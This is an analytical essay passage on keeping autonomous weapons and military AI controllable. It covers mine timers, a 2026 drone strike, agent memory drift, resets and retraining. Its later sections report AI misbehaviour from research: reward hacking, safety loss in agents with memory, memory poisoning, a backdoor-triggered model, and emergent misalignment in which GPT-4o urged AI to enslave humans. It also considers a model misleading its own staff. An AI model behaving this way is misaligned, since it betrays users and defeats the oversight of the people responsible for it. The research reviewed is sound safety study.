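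Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when its time limit expires. Boulanin and colleagues mention stopping, self-destructing or returning to a set area. A drone that shuts down in flight falls on whatever is below, one that self-destructs over a town may kill people, and one that flies home needs working navigation. Armies have decades of experience with this problem from using mines.

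### Mines that switch themselves off

Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines over unfenced, unmarked ground. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons covers these "remotely delivered" mines. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

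The protocol sets two deadlines for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. Anti-vehicle mines delivered in the same way need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

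The backup to self-destruction relies on a part running out, typically a battery. Self-destruction needs a timer and a detonator to work at the right moment, whereas a battery goes flat by itself. A drone's limited battery offers similar protection, although its explosive may remain dangerous after the drone comes down.

*Amended Protocol II* also allows armies to control the area where mines are laid instead of limiting how long the mines operate. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need no self-destruct mechanism if they are inside a marked and fenced area that troops monitor. Mines that spray fragments in one direction need no fence for up to 72 hours, but only if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

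The largest American combat use of self-destructing mines was in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that US forces had used about 118,000 of them, set to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Defense Department said that 99.99 percent self-destruct reliably, which would mean about 12 failed to do so.

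Field evidence suggests more failures than that, but does not give a rate. Military reports from the war recorded more malfunctions than expected among mines and other scattered munitions. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait found a very large number of American duds, including both mines and cluster bomblets. The Department of Defense objected that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with mines and so exaggerated how often the mines failed. That criticism of the combined count is fair, but GAO notes that the department offered no better data.

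The watchdog group POGO cites other government studies that found dud rates of 7 percent to over 10 percent for artillery-fired mines. Those rates don't apply directly to the Gulf War, where aircraft delivered all but about 900 of the mines. According to court documents cited by Human Rights Watch, 40 percent of the anti-personnel mines in another American system, which soldiers set up on the ground, were hazardous duds. Scientists on that project could not build a device that checked every mine's self-destruct mechanism with complete accuracy.

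GAO attributes no American casualties to American mines, but 142 casualties came from mines or other explosives of unknown or misidentified type. Some US commanders were reluctant to scatter mines on ground that their own troops might have to cross. The military benefit of a timer is that an army can use the ground again later, and an army that does not trust the timer loses much of that benefit. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines made no exception for those that self-destruct, so its members evidently did not think a time limit made these weapons acceptable.

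A drone's cut-off could fail in the same way if it depends on the software that also flies the drone, because a single fault could disable both. A separate timer would be safer, and engineers could test it without knowing anything about the recogniser's weights.

### Drones that live for minutes

One-way attack drones have most of the advantages claimed for short missions. Their surroundings have little time to change, and the attack ends the mission and destroys the drone. If short missions were enough, these drones would be among the easiest weapons to control.

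On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike, published on August 24. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, operators had directed the drone to the station and left the choice of exact target to its software, which had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

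Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody could steer or recall the drones, but it does not establish that software chose the targets, because a drone can also fly to stored coordinates without a radio.

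Better evidence for target selection comes from a small Nvidia computer on board, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said it held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Reporters photographed computers of the same kind in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although Ukrainian investigators said they had examined it. Its software was therefore probably meant to choose a target, but this conclusion relies on the account of one side in the war.

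The software's choice was also narrow, because people picked the gas station and the software was to pick an object there. In the terminal guidance common in Ukraine, a pilot has already selected the object. The drone therefore fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system if the Ukrainian account is right.

The cause of the deaths is less clear than the headlines suggest, because nobody has established whether the drone's learned software, its steering or damage in flight made it go wrong near the building. On the published account, it exploded before reaching any propane tank, so it did not mistake a person or a car for one. Its operators had also sent a bomb to a gas station in a city, and a hit on the propane tanks might have killed more people. The strike is weak evidence about target recognition, but it shows that a weapon can kill bystanders on a mission far too short for a time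 limit to help. Keeping such weapons away from cities would have prevented the deaths, and a radio link might have given someone a chance to call off the attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relates an unconfirmed claim that autonomous Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" had already killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

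Short missions help most when people learn something between one mission and the next. Russia launched its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, so its crews could have stopped after the first. But a drone without an antenna sends back no video, and a one-way drone doesn't return for inspection. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the Ukrainians who examined them may have learned more about what went wrong than the Russian crews did.

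This matters more because Russia tests such weapons partly by using them. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes the Molniya as the product of quick experiments by volunteers and civilian engineers, and says the state expands such projects only after they have proved effective in battle.

### Whether long runs make models less consistent

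A recogniser that treats every camera frame separately should not become more erratic the longer it runs, unless the kind of images it receives changes. A language model working as an agent can, because an odd choice early on can affect every later step.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes become less consistent as they work for longer. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

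error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the variance divided by the whole error. In a simple version, a run scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Share of runs that are correct | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
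| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model in the bottom row is by far the best, although it has the highest incoherence. A commander should therefore look at the total error before considering how much of it is incoherent. If two models have the same total error, however, the more incoherent one is harder to plan around, because random errors are harder to avoid than errors that occur only in snow.

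The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was incoherent.

Harder tasks also take longer, which could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate, so difficulty probably does not explain the whole result. The comparison does not prove that length causes incoherence, because an attempt may become long after the model has taken an unusual approach.

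Allowing models more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to notice and correct mistakes. So cutting a model's reasoning short may be the wrong way to make it consistent. Limiting how many actions it takes before a person reviews them seems more promising, though the experiments did not test that.

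Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. The bias stayed the same. A headquarters can ask its model for ten plans and compare them, but a weapon's attacks cannot be averaged this way. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the world are often impossible to undo.

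A drone can navigate more accurately on a long flight with frequent position corrections than on a short flight with none. Suppose it estimates its position by adding up its own movements, and each step adds a random error of one metre. The typical error after n steps is √n metres, or 10 metres after 100 steps and 100 metres after 10,000. If the drone also regularly compares the ground below with stored terrain images, as the Molniya reportedly does, each good match removes most of the accumulated error.

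The study provides little direct evidence about weapons. None of its tasks was military, its models date from 2025, and it did not investigate why the inconsistency grows. It cites research in which longer reasoning made answers worse, but also research in which more capable models did better on long tasks. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Better models may therefore succeed more often on long runs without their remaining failures becoming easier to foresee.

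A time limit may also affect a language model that knows about it. GPT-5.2's aggression under deadlines in Payne's simulated crises suggests this, although those deadlines applied to the crisis, not to how long the model could run. A staff that wants to keep its model's runs short would still do well to test whether telling the model about the limit changes its advice and, if it does, to have separate software end the run without telling the model.

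## Limiting what a system learns and remembers in use

A system that carries what it learns from one mission to the next moves further and further from the version that engineers tested, even if each mission is short. This is a second argument for a short life, here meaning how long the system keeps what it learns rather than how long it flies.

### A lesson from another war

In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, Scherer (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon that several armies have used without breaking the law. One of these weapons has fought in cities in the Caucasus. An American lieutenant then takes it into street fighting in Sana'a, with orders to strike any sniper nests it detects. The weapon fires a grenade at a house because snipers in the Caucasus often used houses with similar features. There are no snipers inside, and ten civilians die. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known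 the house was an unlikely nest, because glare from a nearby glass building reduces visibility there when patrols pass.

The officers had all used this model before and had given similar orders without incident. Scherer argues that such experience is only half of what they needed. "Type training" teaches a soldier how a model of weapon works and how it learns. "Unit familiarity" is knowledge of what an individual weapon has learned in its earlier fights. A soldier who can operate one M777 howitzer can operate any other, because howitzers don't learn. But an army with fifty weapons that learn separately has to get to know each one, and it may be unclear beforehand which of a weapon's experiences will matter in the next city.

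Wiping the unit's memory of the Caucasus would have removed the false lesson about houses. The unit would still not have accounted for the glare, which its programmers had left out, so it might have attacked another wrong house after the reset. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often lessons carry over badly. But it illustrates why a clean record is weak reassurance about a system that learns, since part of that record comes from earlier versions of the system.

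### Three designs

Newer software can learn without any change to its weights. Many language-model agents keep notes from one task to the next, and *DriftGuard* (2026) describes lasting memory as a standard component of the agents that companies deploy. That gives three designs to compare:

| Design | What changes in use | What a user has to know to predict it | What a reset has to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
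| Frozen system without memory | Only the input | The tested version and the surroundings | Nothing |
| Field learning | The weights | Also what this unit has experienced | The tested weights |
| Frozen weights with memory | Notes, summaries and conversation history | Also what the memory holds and when the software uses it | The starting notes and an empty conversation |

All the text that a language model receives with a request is called its context, and memory works by changing it:

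1. After a task, the model writes a short note on what worked, and the software saves it.
2. When a new request arrives, the software searches for saved notes that resemble it.
3. It puts those notes, and the conversation so far, in front of the request.
4. The model calculates its answer from the whole text.

A model with frozen weights gives the same probabilities only for the same text, and by the third step the text has changed. Suppose a staff officer asks a model whether a certain house in Sana'a is a sniper nest. With an empty memory, "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores 1, so at a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" 27 percent of the time. If the software then adds a note from the Caucasus that snipers favour houses of this shape, and this raises the score of "yes" to 3, the model answers "yes" 73 percent of the time. It has made the same mistake as Scherer's weapon, but an engineer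 who checked the weights would find them unchanged. An officer can at least read the note, while nobody can read a lesson stored in weights.

A long conversation can have the same effect without any saved notes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 percent. Some change is unsurprising, since its opponent was trying to persuade it. The shifts were mostly smaller after reading, which is closer to what a staff adviser does, although Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 percent of political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. A planning model that has been reading one agency's reports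 for a week could give different advice from a fresh copy.

### How memory goes wrong

A single bad lesson may be enough to make a system that learns in use misbehave. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had inferred that refunds earn good ratings.

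When Shao and colleagues let models train their own weights instead, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, which gives regular tests a better chance of catching the problem. However, ten test requests to one agent are weak evidence of a general difference. In another experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests before it had any memory and 54.4 percent after it had collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Telling it to treat its notes as references raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 percent.

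Memory can also do harm when no single entry is wrong. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a medical office assistant that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and later copies them into a reply to another diabetic patient. They gave the same test requests to agents with longer and longer histories, with no attacker involved. In two simulated offices, the share of requests where memory caused a violation rose to between 30 and 50 percent for agents that searched far back for similar notes. It stayed at about 10 to 20 percent for an agent that used only recent notes. The test requests were chosen because they were prone to violations, so a real office would see lower rates, but a random set of requests showed the same upward trend. Limiting how far back a memory reaches therefore looks like a useful safeguard that is less drastic than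 wiping it.

A saved note can also lose the context that made it true. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models remembered details of a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task. The irrelevant details affected the work of all eight, for instance by leading a model to choose a quick check over a comprehensive one. Depending on the model, an average of 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings got worse, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. The scenarios were worst cases that the researchers had refined to produce the effect, so the cause they identified matters more here than the percentages. Common memory software often saved a preference as a general rule and dropped its context. In the same way, an instruction not to wait for confirmation on a particular road tonight could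 be saved as a general instruction not to wait for confirmation.

Finally, agents wear out their notes by rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had agents solve a long series of visual puzzles while managing their own memory:

| Model | Correct without memory | Correct at best | Correct after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
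| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with a higher score than it had without memory. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 fell from 100 percent to about 54 percent on 19 puzzles it had already solved, even though it drew its lessons from correct solutions. It stayed at 100 percent when it condensed all the solutions at once. The loss came from rewriting the lessons repeatedly, and agents that kept the original records generally performed better. An army that tested such an agent only briefly might stop near its peak performance and miss the later decline.

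### What a reset restores and what it loses

The clearest evidence for resets comes from image recognition. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested recognisers on streams of 7.5 million pictures with slowly changing distortions, as when fog turns to rain. Nobody supplies correct labels in use, so a learning method called Tent adjusts the network's weights to make it more confident in its existing predictions, which also reinforces its mistakes. On streams of medium difficulty, a recogniser with fixed weights got 17.3 percent of pictures right, while Tent got 1.4 percent. A recogniser that learned in use but returned to its original weights every 1,000 batches got 38.9 percent.

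The version with resets used a different learning rule from Tent's, but without resets that rule scored only 1.1 percent. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran the comparison and found a smaller gap, between 19.0 percent without resets and 39.4 percent with them. They also found that one newer method did equally well without resets at medium difficulty. Resets helped that method only in the hardest conditions, raising its accuracy from 12.5 to 15.4 percent.

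Each full reset also lowers accuracy while the recogniser relearns what it lost. Lim and colleagues instead check whether predictions are becoming concentrated on a few labels, a sign of approaching collapse, and then reset only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output. This raised the figure in the hardest conditions to 22.2 percent. But a partly reset network is a mixture of old and new weights that nobody has tested, which is a problem for a commander. A full reset is less accurate but returns the drone to a version with a test report.

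An agent can lose even more when its memory is wiped. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model banking tasks and let it keep notes. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received corrections. They work for the company that makes the memory software, and the agent was given each task four times, which favours an agent that keeps notes. Still, wiping a headquarters' agent could discard much local knowledge, such as which bridge is down or what the enemy's latest decoy looks like. Resetting it to notes that officers have checked would lose less than erasing everything.

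Deleting a single bad note is not enough. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, found that agents went on using information after its deletion from memory, because their summaries and plans already drew on it. Two remedies worked: a full reset, or a return to a saved state from before the information arrived, followed by a replay of everything since then without it. The replay takes

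steps to repeat = total steps − step at which the information arrived + 1

If a false report reached an agent at step 90 of 100, the agent has to repeat only the last 11 steps instead of all 100. The experiments used small open models, but the reasoning applies to larger ones too. Repeating steps assumes that the agent's later actions had no lasting effects outside the computer, so a staff can redo the drafting of a plan but not a strike.

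Replacing the model does not clear its memory either. Tablan and colleagues found that each of two models did better with notes that the other had written, so a headquarters that changes supplier but keeps the notes may pass on bad lessons along with good ones. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), agents regained from saved notes some of the knowledge that developers had removed from the weights, so a reset has to cover both the weights and the notes.

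### The case for learning in the field

An enemy keeps adapting while an army tests the next version of its system. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that opposing forces change in response to each other, so designers cannot foresee every situation their system will meet. Large networks take days or weeks to train, which is too slow to keep up with these changes. Drones that had learned different things in different places would also be less likely to share a weakness that an enemy could find by capturing one.

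Preventing a system from learning in use can put soldiers and civilians at risk, so it is not automatically the cautious choice. Suppose a force launches 200 drones a day and a new decoy attracts 40 percent of them. If engineers need ten days to retrain and test the recogniser, the force loses 800 drones to decoys. If the drones learn to ignore the decoy within a day, it loses 80 and has 720 more to protect soldiers. When jamming cuts off a forward unit, learning in use may be the only way to correct its drones. Similarly, if families move into an abandoned barracks, a weapon that cannot learn of the change will keep treating the building as a barracks.

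This case is strong on the need for speed but weaker on whether the weapon will learn the right lesson. The weapon needs feedback to learn that a target was a decoy, and a one-way drone is destroyed before it can get any. Press and colleagues' results show what can go wrong when software learns from its own guesses. The enemy can also manipulate what the weapon learns, for instance by putting out dummy tanks until the drones learn to ignore them and then sending real ones. Feldman and colleagues themselves warn that more adaptable classifiers are easier to manipulate, and *DriftGuard* cites attacks that plant false memories in agents through ordinary web pages. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out a legal difficulty as well, which is that the US directive on autonomous weapons does not define how large an update must be to require new tests.

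People can achieve some of the speed of a self-learning weapon by updating the system themselves. Feldman and colleagues describe how crews prepare Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors draws up packages of automated behaviour for the coming mission, which the captain can activate. A drone unit could handle a decoy in a similar way. Someone would confirm what it is, and the staff would write a rule to exclude it, test the rule on the previous day's footage and load it that evening. Some decoys differ from real targets in ways that are hard to put into a rule, and for those only retraining will help.

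If an agent learns in use, having it store what it learns in notes that officers can read and approve seems easier to control than updating its weights. This judgement is provisional because, according to *Continual-ARC* (2026), nobody has yet compared the two methods on recurring tasks.

### What freezing and resetting leave

Freezing the weights of a recogniser without memory prevents all the surprises that learning in use can cause. An agent that keeps notes can still surprise its operators because of what its notes and conversation contain. A full reset of weights, notes and conversation removes everything the system has learned in use, including anything an enemy planted. It also makes type training sufficient again, because every unit of the same version is then alike.

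Neither measure repairs a flaw in the tested version. A recogniser that fails in snow will still do so after every reset. A language model will still draw its words at random unless engineers prevent this, and rival systems will still react to it in ways its testers did not see.

A system's surroundings also change while it is in use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages that one Enron employee received between January 2000 and August 2001, as the energy company approached collapse. Violations increased even for a version without memory, which they attribute to a surge in messages and increasingly sensitive topics. A drone that starts each morning from the same tested weights can likewise become less predictable over a month in which the enemy repaints its trucks and refugees start using the road.

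## Retraining as a way to direct a system

To fix a recogniser that fails in snow, engineers have to change its tested weights, usually by retraining it. A commander could also use retraining to direct a force, for example by having engineers train every machine to leave a new kind of vehicle alone.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a drone unit discovers on Monday that its drones keep attacking a new kind of plywood tank. A retraining cycle would go roughly like this:

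1. The unit collects Monday's footage, along with the score that the recogniser gave each object.
2. People label the pictures, marking which objects were tanks, which were decoys and which were neither.
3. Engineers start from the current weights and train further on a mixture of new and old pictures.
4. They test the new version on pictures that they kept out of training.
5. Once someone with authority approves it, they load the new weights onto the drones and tell the crews what has changed.

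The footage used to retrain a system gives a lopsided record of its mistakes, because people notice some more easily than others. If a drone hits a plywood tank, the debris reveals the mistake, but if it flies past a real tank, there may be no sign that it missed one. West, Keene and colleagues, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system's training data included no such behaviour, and it did not recognise the Marines as people. West and colleagues think that retraining on the missed detections would have stopped the same tricks from working on later days. That is plausible for an exercise, where the Marines can explain afterwards what they did, but an enemy who gets past a camera will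 not explain how.

Labelling takes a lot of human work. Allen (2017) reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets of Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven platform. At 30 seconds an image, that comes to more than 1,250 hours. Correcting a single fault takes far fewer images, but a decoy that fooled the recogniser may also fool a tired labeller. Allen also warns that enemies can "poison" training data, for example by planting misleading images in it.

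Some faults lie outside a model's weights. In *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) concludes that data are the main constraint on military AI, and describes a sonar study in which a model failed because the sensor data were poor. Retraining it on more of the same recordings would probably have helped little.

### Changing every copy

Engineers can send corrected weights to every drone at once. They can test the new version on thousands of recorded situations before any drone flies with it, and restore the old version if the new one performs poorly. An army cannot retrain all its soldiers at once, test them overnight on thousands of past patrols, or undo their training.

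Retraining can also impose new limits, and it lets a commander influence behaviour that no written setting describes. Suppose a local truce protects the vehicles that repair water pipes. A map boundary cannot express this, and nobody could write a dependable rule for what such a vehicle looks like from 300 metres up. But engineers can retrain the recogniser on several hundred pictures of repair vehicles labelled as things to leave alone. If a language model drafts the plans, they can train it by rewarding drafts that keep strikes away from the repair crews.

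When a written rule is enough, it is usually a better choice than retraining. A map boundary always stops the drone from crossing the river if the drone knows its position, whereas retraining only makes the drone less likely to attack a repair vehicle.

Retraining is also a slow kind of control. It cannot help a drone that is already in the air, and until the cycle is complete every new launch carries the old fault:

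launches with the known fault = launches per day × days to retrain

A unit that launches 50 drones a day and needs three days to retrain will send out 150 more with the fault, unless the commander grounds them or restricts where they fly. Much of the military interest in retraining is therefore in shortening the cycle.

### How fast armed forces retrain

An early example is Project Maven, whose software was helping analysts in the Middle East in December 2017 to identify people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software was right about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trials, and about 80 percent just over a week in, after a handful of updates. The developers had trained it on archived footage from other parts of the region, so local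 footage could supply what the training data lacked.

This is good evidence that quick updates can help, though it was not a controlled measurement, and some of the later footage may have been easier. The gain also did not guarantee high accuracy later. In 2024 the Maven platform's accuracy was back at about 60 percent, though on different tasks.

Maven's users could also tolerate mistakes in 2017 because the tool, as Allen describes it, counted objects for analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user of its successor can select a target that the AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike. A bad update to the detection software could therefore do more harm today than in 2017.

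Software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, changed much faster. The jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team learned to upload adapted AI software quickly, sometimes while the jet was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. That figure covers all edits to this software, so it does not show how often the team retrained an AI pilot.

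An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could update the AI pilots from flight data and fly them again within hours, and credited the aircraft's safety trip system, which can cut off the experimental software. The programme could take risks with software it kept changing because the separate trip system stayed the same and limited the damage. Cheap attack drones usually lack a comparable safety system.

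West and colleagues recount that in mid-2022 Russian forces in Ukraine began using camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model, and within days a software patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions. West and colleagues admire the speed but worry about the method, because nobody was required to check the quality of such changes, and units that each dealt with their own volunteers could end up with incompatible versions.

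Larger weapons have begun to follow, including the US Navy's Aegis, made by Lockheed Martin. According to the company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), its specialists now use mission data to update files of weights that help the radar tell real threats from false alarms. The company says this takes days or even hours, down from weeks or months, because the certified software around the weights stays the same and much of the testing is automatic.

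This account comes from the maker and includes no figures for false alarms or missed threats before and after an update. The company also wants to move the processing aboard ship so that Aegis can learn in "almost realtime". Retraining that fast would be nearly the same as learning in the field, and people would have little time to examine a new version.

West and colleagues want the Australian Army to make such changes routine. They consider adapting a system during a fight unrealistic with current technology, and propose that a specialist unit produce, check and deliver updates between engagements, within 24 to 72 hours. Commanders would set limits beforehand on what the unit may change, and the unit would test each update on a simulated copy of the system before using it. They suggest updates could even arrive daily, as new cryptographic keys do.

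Unlike a new set of weights, however, a new daily key leaves the radio working exactly as it did the day before, so its operator has nothing to relearn.

### Sixty cases fixed and twenty broken

Suppose engineers test two versions of a recogniser on the same 1,000 pictures. Version one gets 900 right, and version two gets 940. The totals suggest a simple improvement, but comparing the versions picture by picture gives more detail:

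| | Version two right | Version two wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version one right** | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| **Version one wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Retraining fixed 60 cases and broke 20 that used to work, which engineers call regressions. The number of regressions cannot be worked out from the totals alone, which are consistent with anything from 0 to 60.

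Whether version two is better also depends on which cases it newly gets wrong. If the 60 corrections are trucks that version one overlooked and the 20 regressions are ambulances that version two labels as tanks, most commanders would rather keep version one.

The regressions matter most to an experienced crew. Suppose the crew knows exactly which pictures version one gets wrong, ignores the software there and judges those pictures by eye, getting 80 percent of them right. With version one, the crew and software together get 980 right. The crew then receives version two and carries on as before. It trusts the software on the 900 familiar pictures, of which 20 are now wrong, and judges the other 100 by eye:

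| What the crew does | Right with version one | Right with version two |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 900 | 940 |
| Relies on its experience of version one | 980 | 960 |
| Has learned where version two fails | Does not apply | 988 |

The software has improved by 40 cases, but the experienced crew's results have worsened by 20. The loss is temporary if the crew has time to learn where version two fails, after which it does better than ever. A unit that receives new weights every day may never learn where its current version fails. In Maven's 2017 trials, the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

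Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measure an update's compatibility as the share of previously correct cases that stay correct, which is 880 ÷ 900, or about 98 percent, in the example. In three prediction tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to make new mistakes cost extra during retraining:

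penalty = ordinary error + λ × error on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes retraining less likely to cause regressions, which are new errors on pictures the old version got right, but it usually lowers overall accuracy. A drone unit might sensibly accept a version that gets 930 pictures right with only five regressions, since its crews would have less to unlearn.

A fast cycle can also leave testers with only a day's footage, which may be too little to tell whether an update helped. With 100 pictures instead of 1,000, the same proportions would give six corrections and two regressions. A change that was equally likely to help or hurt would produce a split at least that uneven about 29 percent of the time.

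### Why new lessons can erase old ones

Regressions happen because different cases share the same weights. A toy recogniser with two weights shows how. It gives an object a score of

score for "tank" = 1.0 × barrel + 0.2 × tracks

where each feature counts as 1 if the camera can see it and 0 if not, and it reports a tank at 0.9 or above. A plywood decoy with a pole for a barrel and no tracks scores 1.0, so the drone attacks it. Engineers retrain on pictures of the decoy until the barrel's weight falls to 0.8. The weight for tracks stays the same, because the decoy has none.

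The decoy now scores 0.8, and the drone ignores it. A tank in the open scores 1.0 and still counts as a tank. But a tank in tall grass that hides its tracks has dropped from 1.0 to 0.8, so the drone misses it. Nobody intended that change, and testing will reveal it only if the test includes tanks in tall grass. A real network has many more features that could distinguish the decoy from a tank, but if the retraining pictures contain no tanks in grass, the training error does not push the network to use them.

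A network can lose much of what it has learned when it is retrained, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a number. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost its ability to add one.

Engineers have good defences against forgetting. The simplest is to mix old pictures with the new ones, as in the cycle described above, so that the training program also counts errors on old cases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another in 2017, which is to estimate how much each weight matters to the old task and make important weights expensive to move:

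penalty = error on new pictures + strength × sum of [importance × (change in weight)²]

Both defences work only for the skills engineers remember to protect. An army that no longer has its winter pictures, or never received them from the supplier, cannot mix them into the new training data. Protecting old skills too strongly also makes it harder for the system to learn new ones.

Retraining can weaken a language model's safeguards as well as its skills. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on harmless instruction data could make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A headquarters that retrained its model on ordinary staff work would therefore need to test again whether the model observed limits that the new data did not cover.

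### When a narrow lesson spreads

A language model can also learn things that its training examples never taught directly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives insecure code without any warning. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were badly misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In some of the misaligned answers, the model argued that AI should enslave humans.

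The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this, because when the users in a control experiment asked for the same code for a computer security class, the resulting model did not misbehave broadly. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something from the harm the examples implied, such as that it should act like an assistant that betrays its users. Another version learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It also misbehaved broadly only when the phrase was there, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found little wrong.

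Later work connects this to cheating during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable there, partly prevents the bad behavior from spreading.

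Armed forces might have reason to worry about this, because some conduct they want to teach looks like misconduct in other settings. Suppose engineers retrain a planning model to devise deceptions against the enemy, which the laws of war generally allow. The model might learn only to deceive the enemy, or it might also become more likely to mislead its own staff. Betley and colleagues' control experiment suggests that the training examples should state the legitimate purpose of each deception, but the experiment was about insecure code, so it is weak evidence about military planning.

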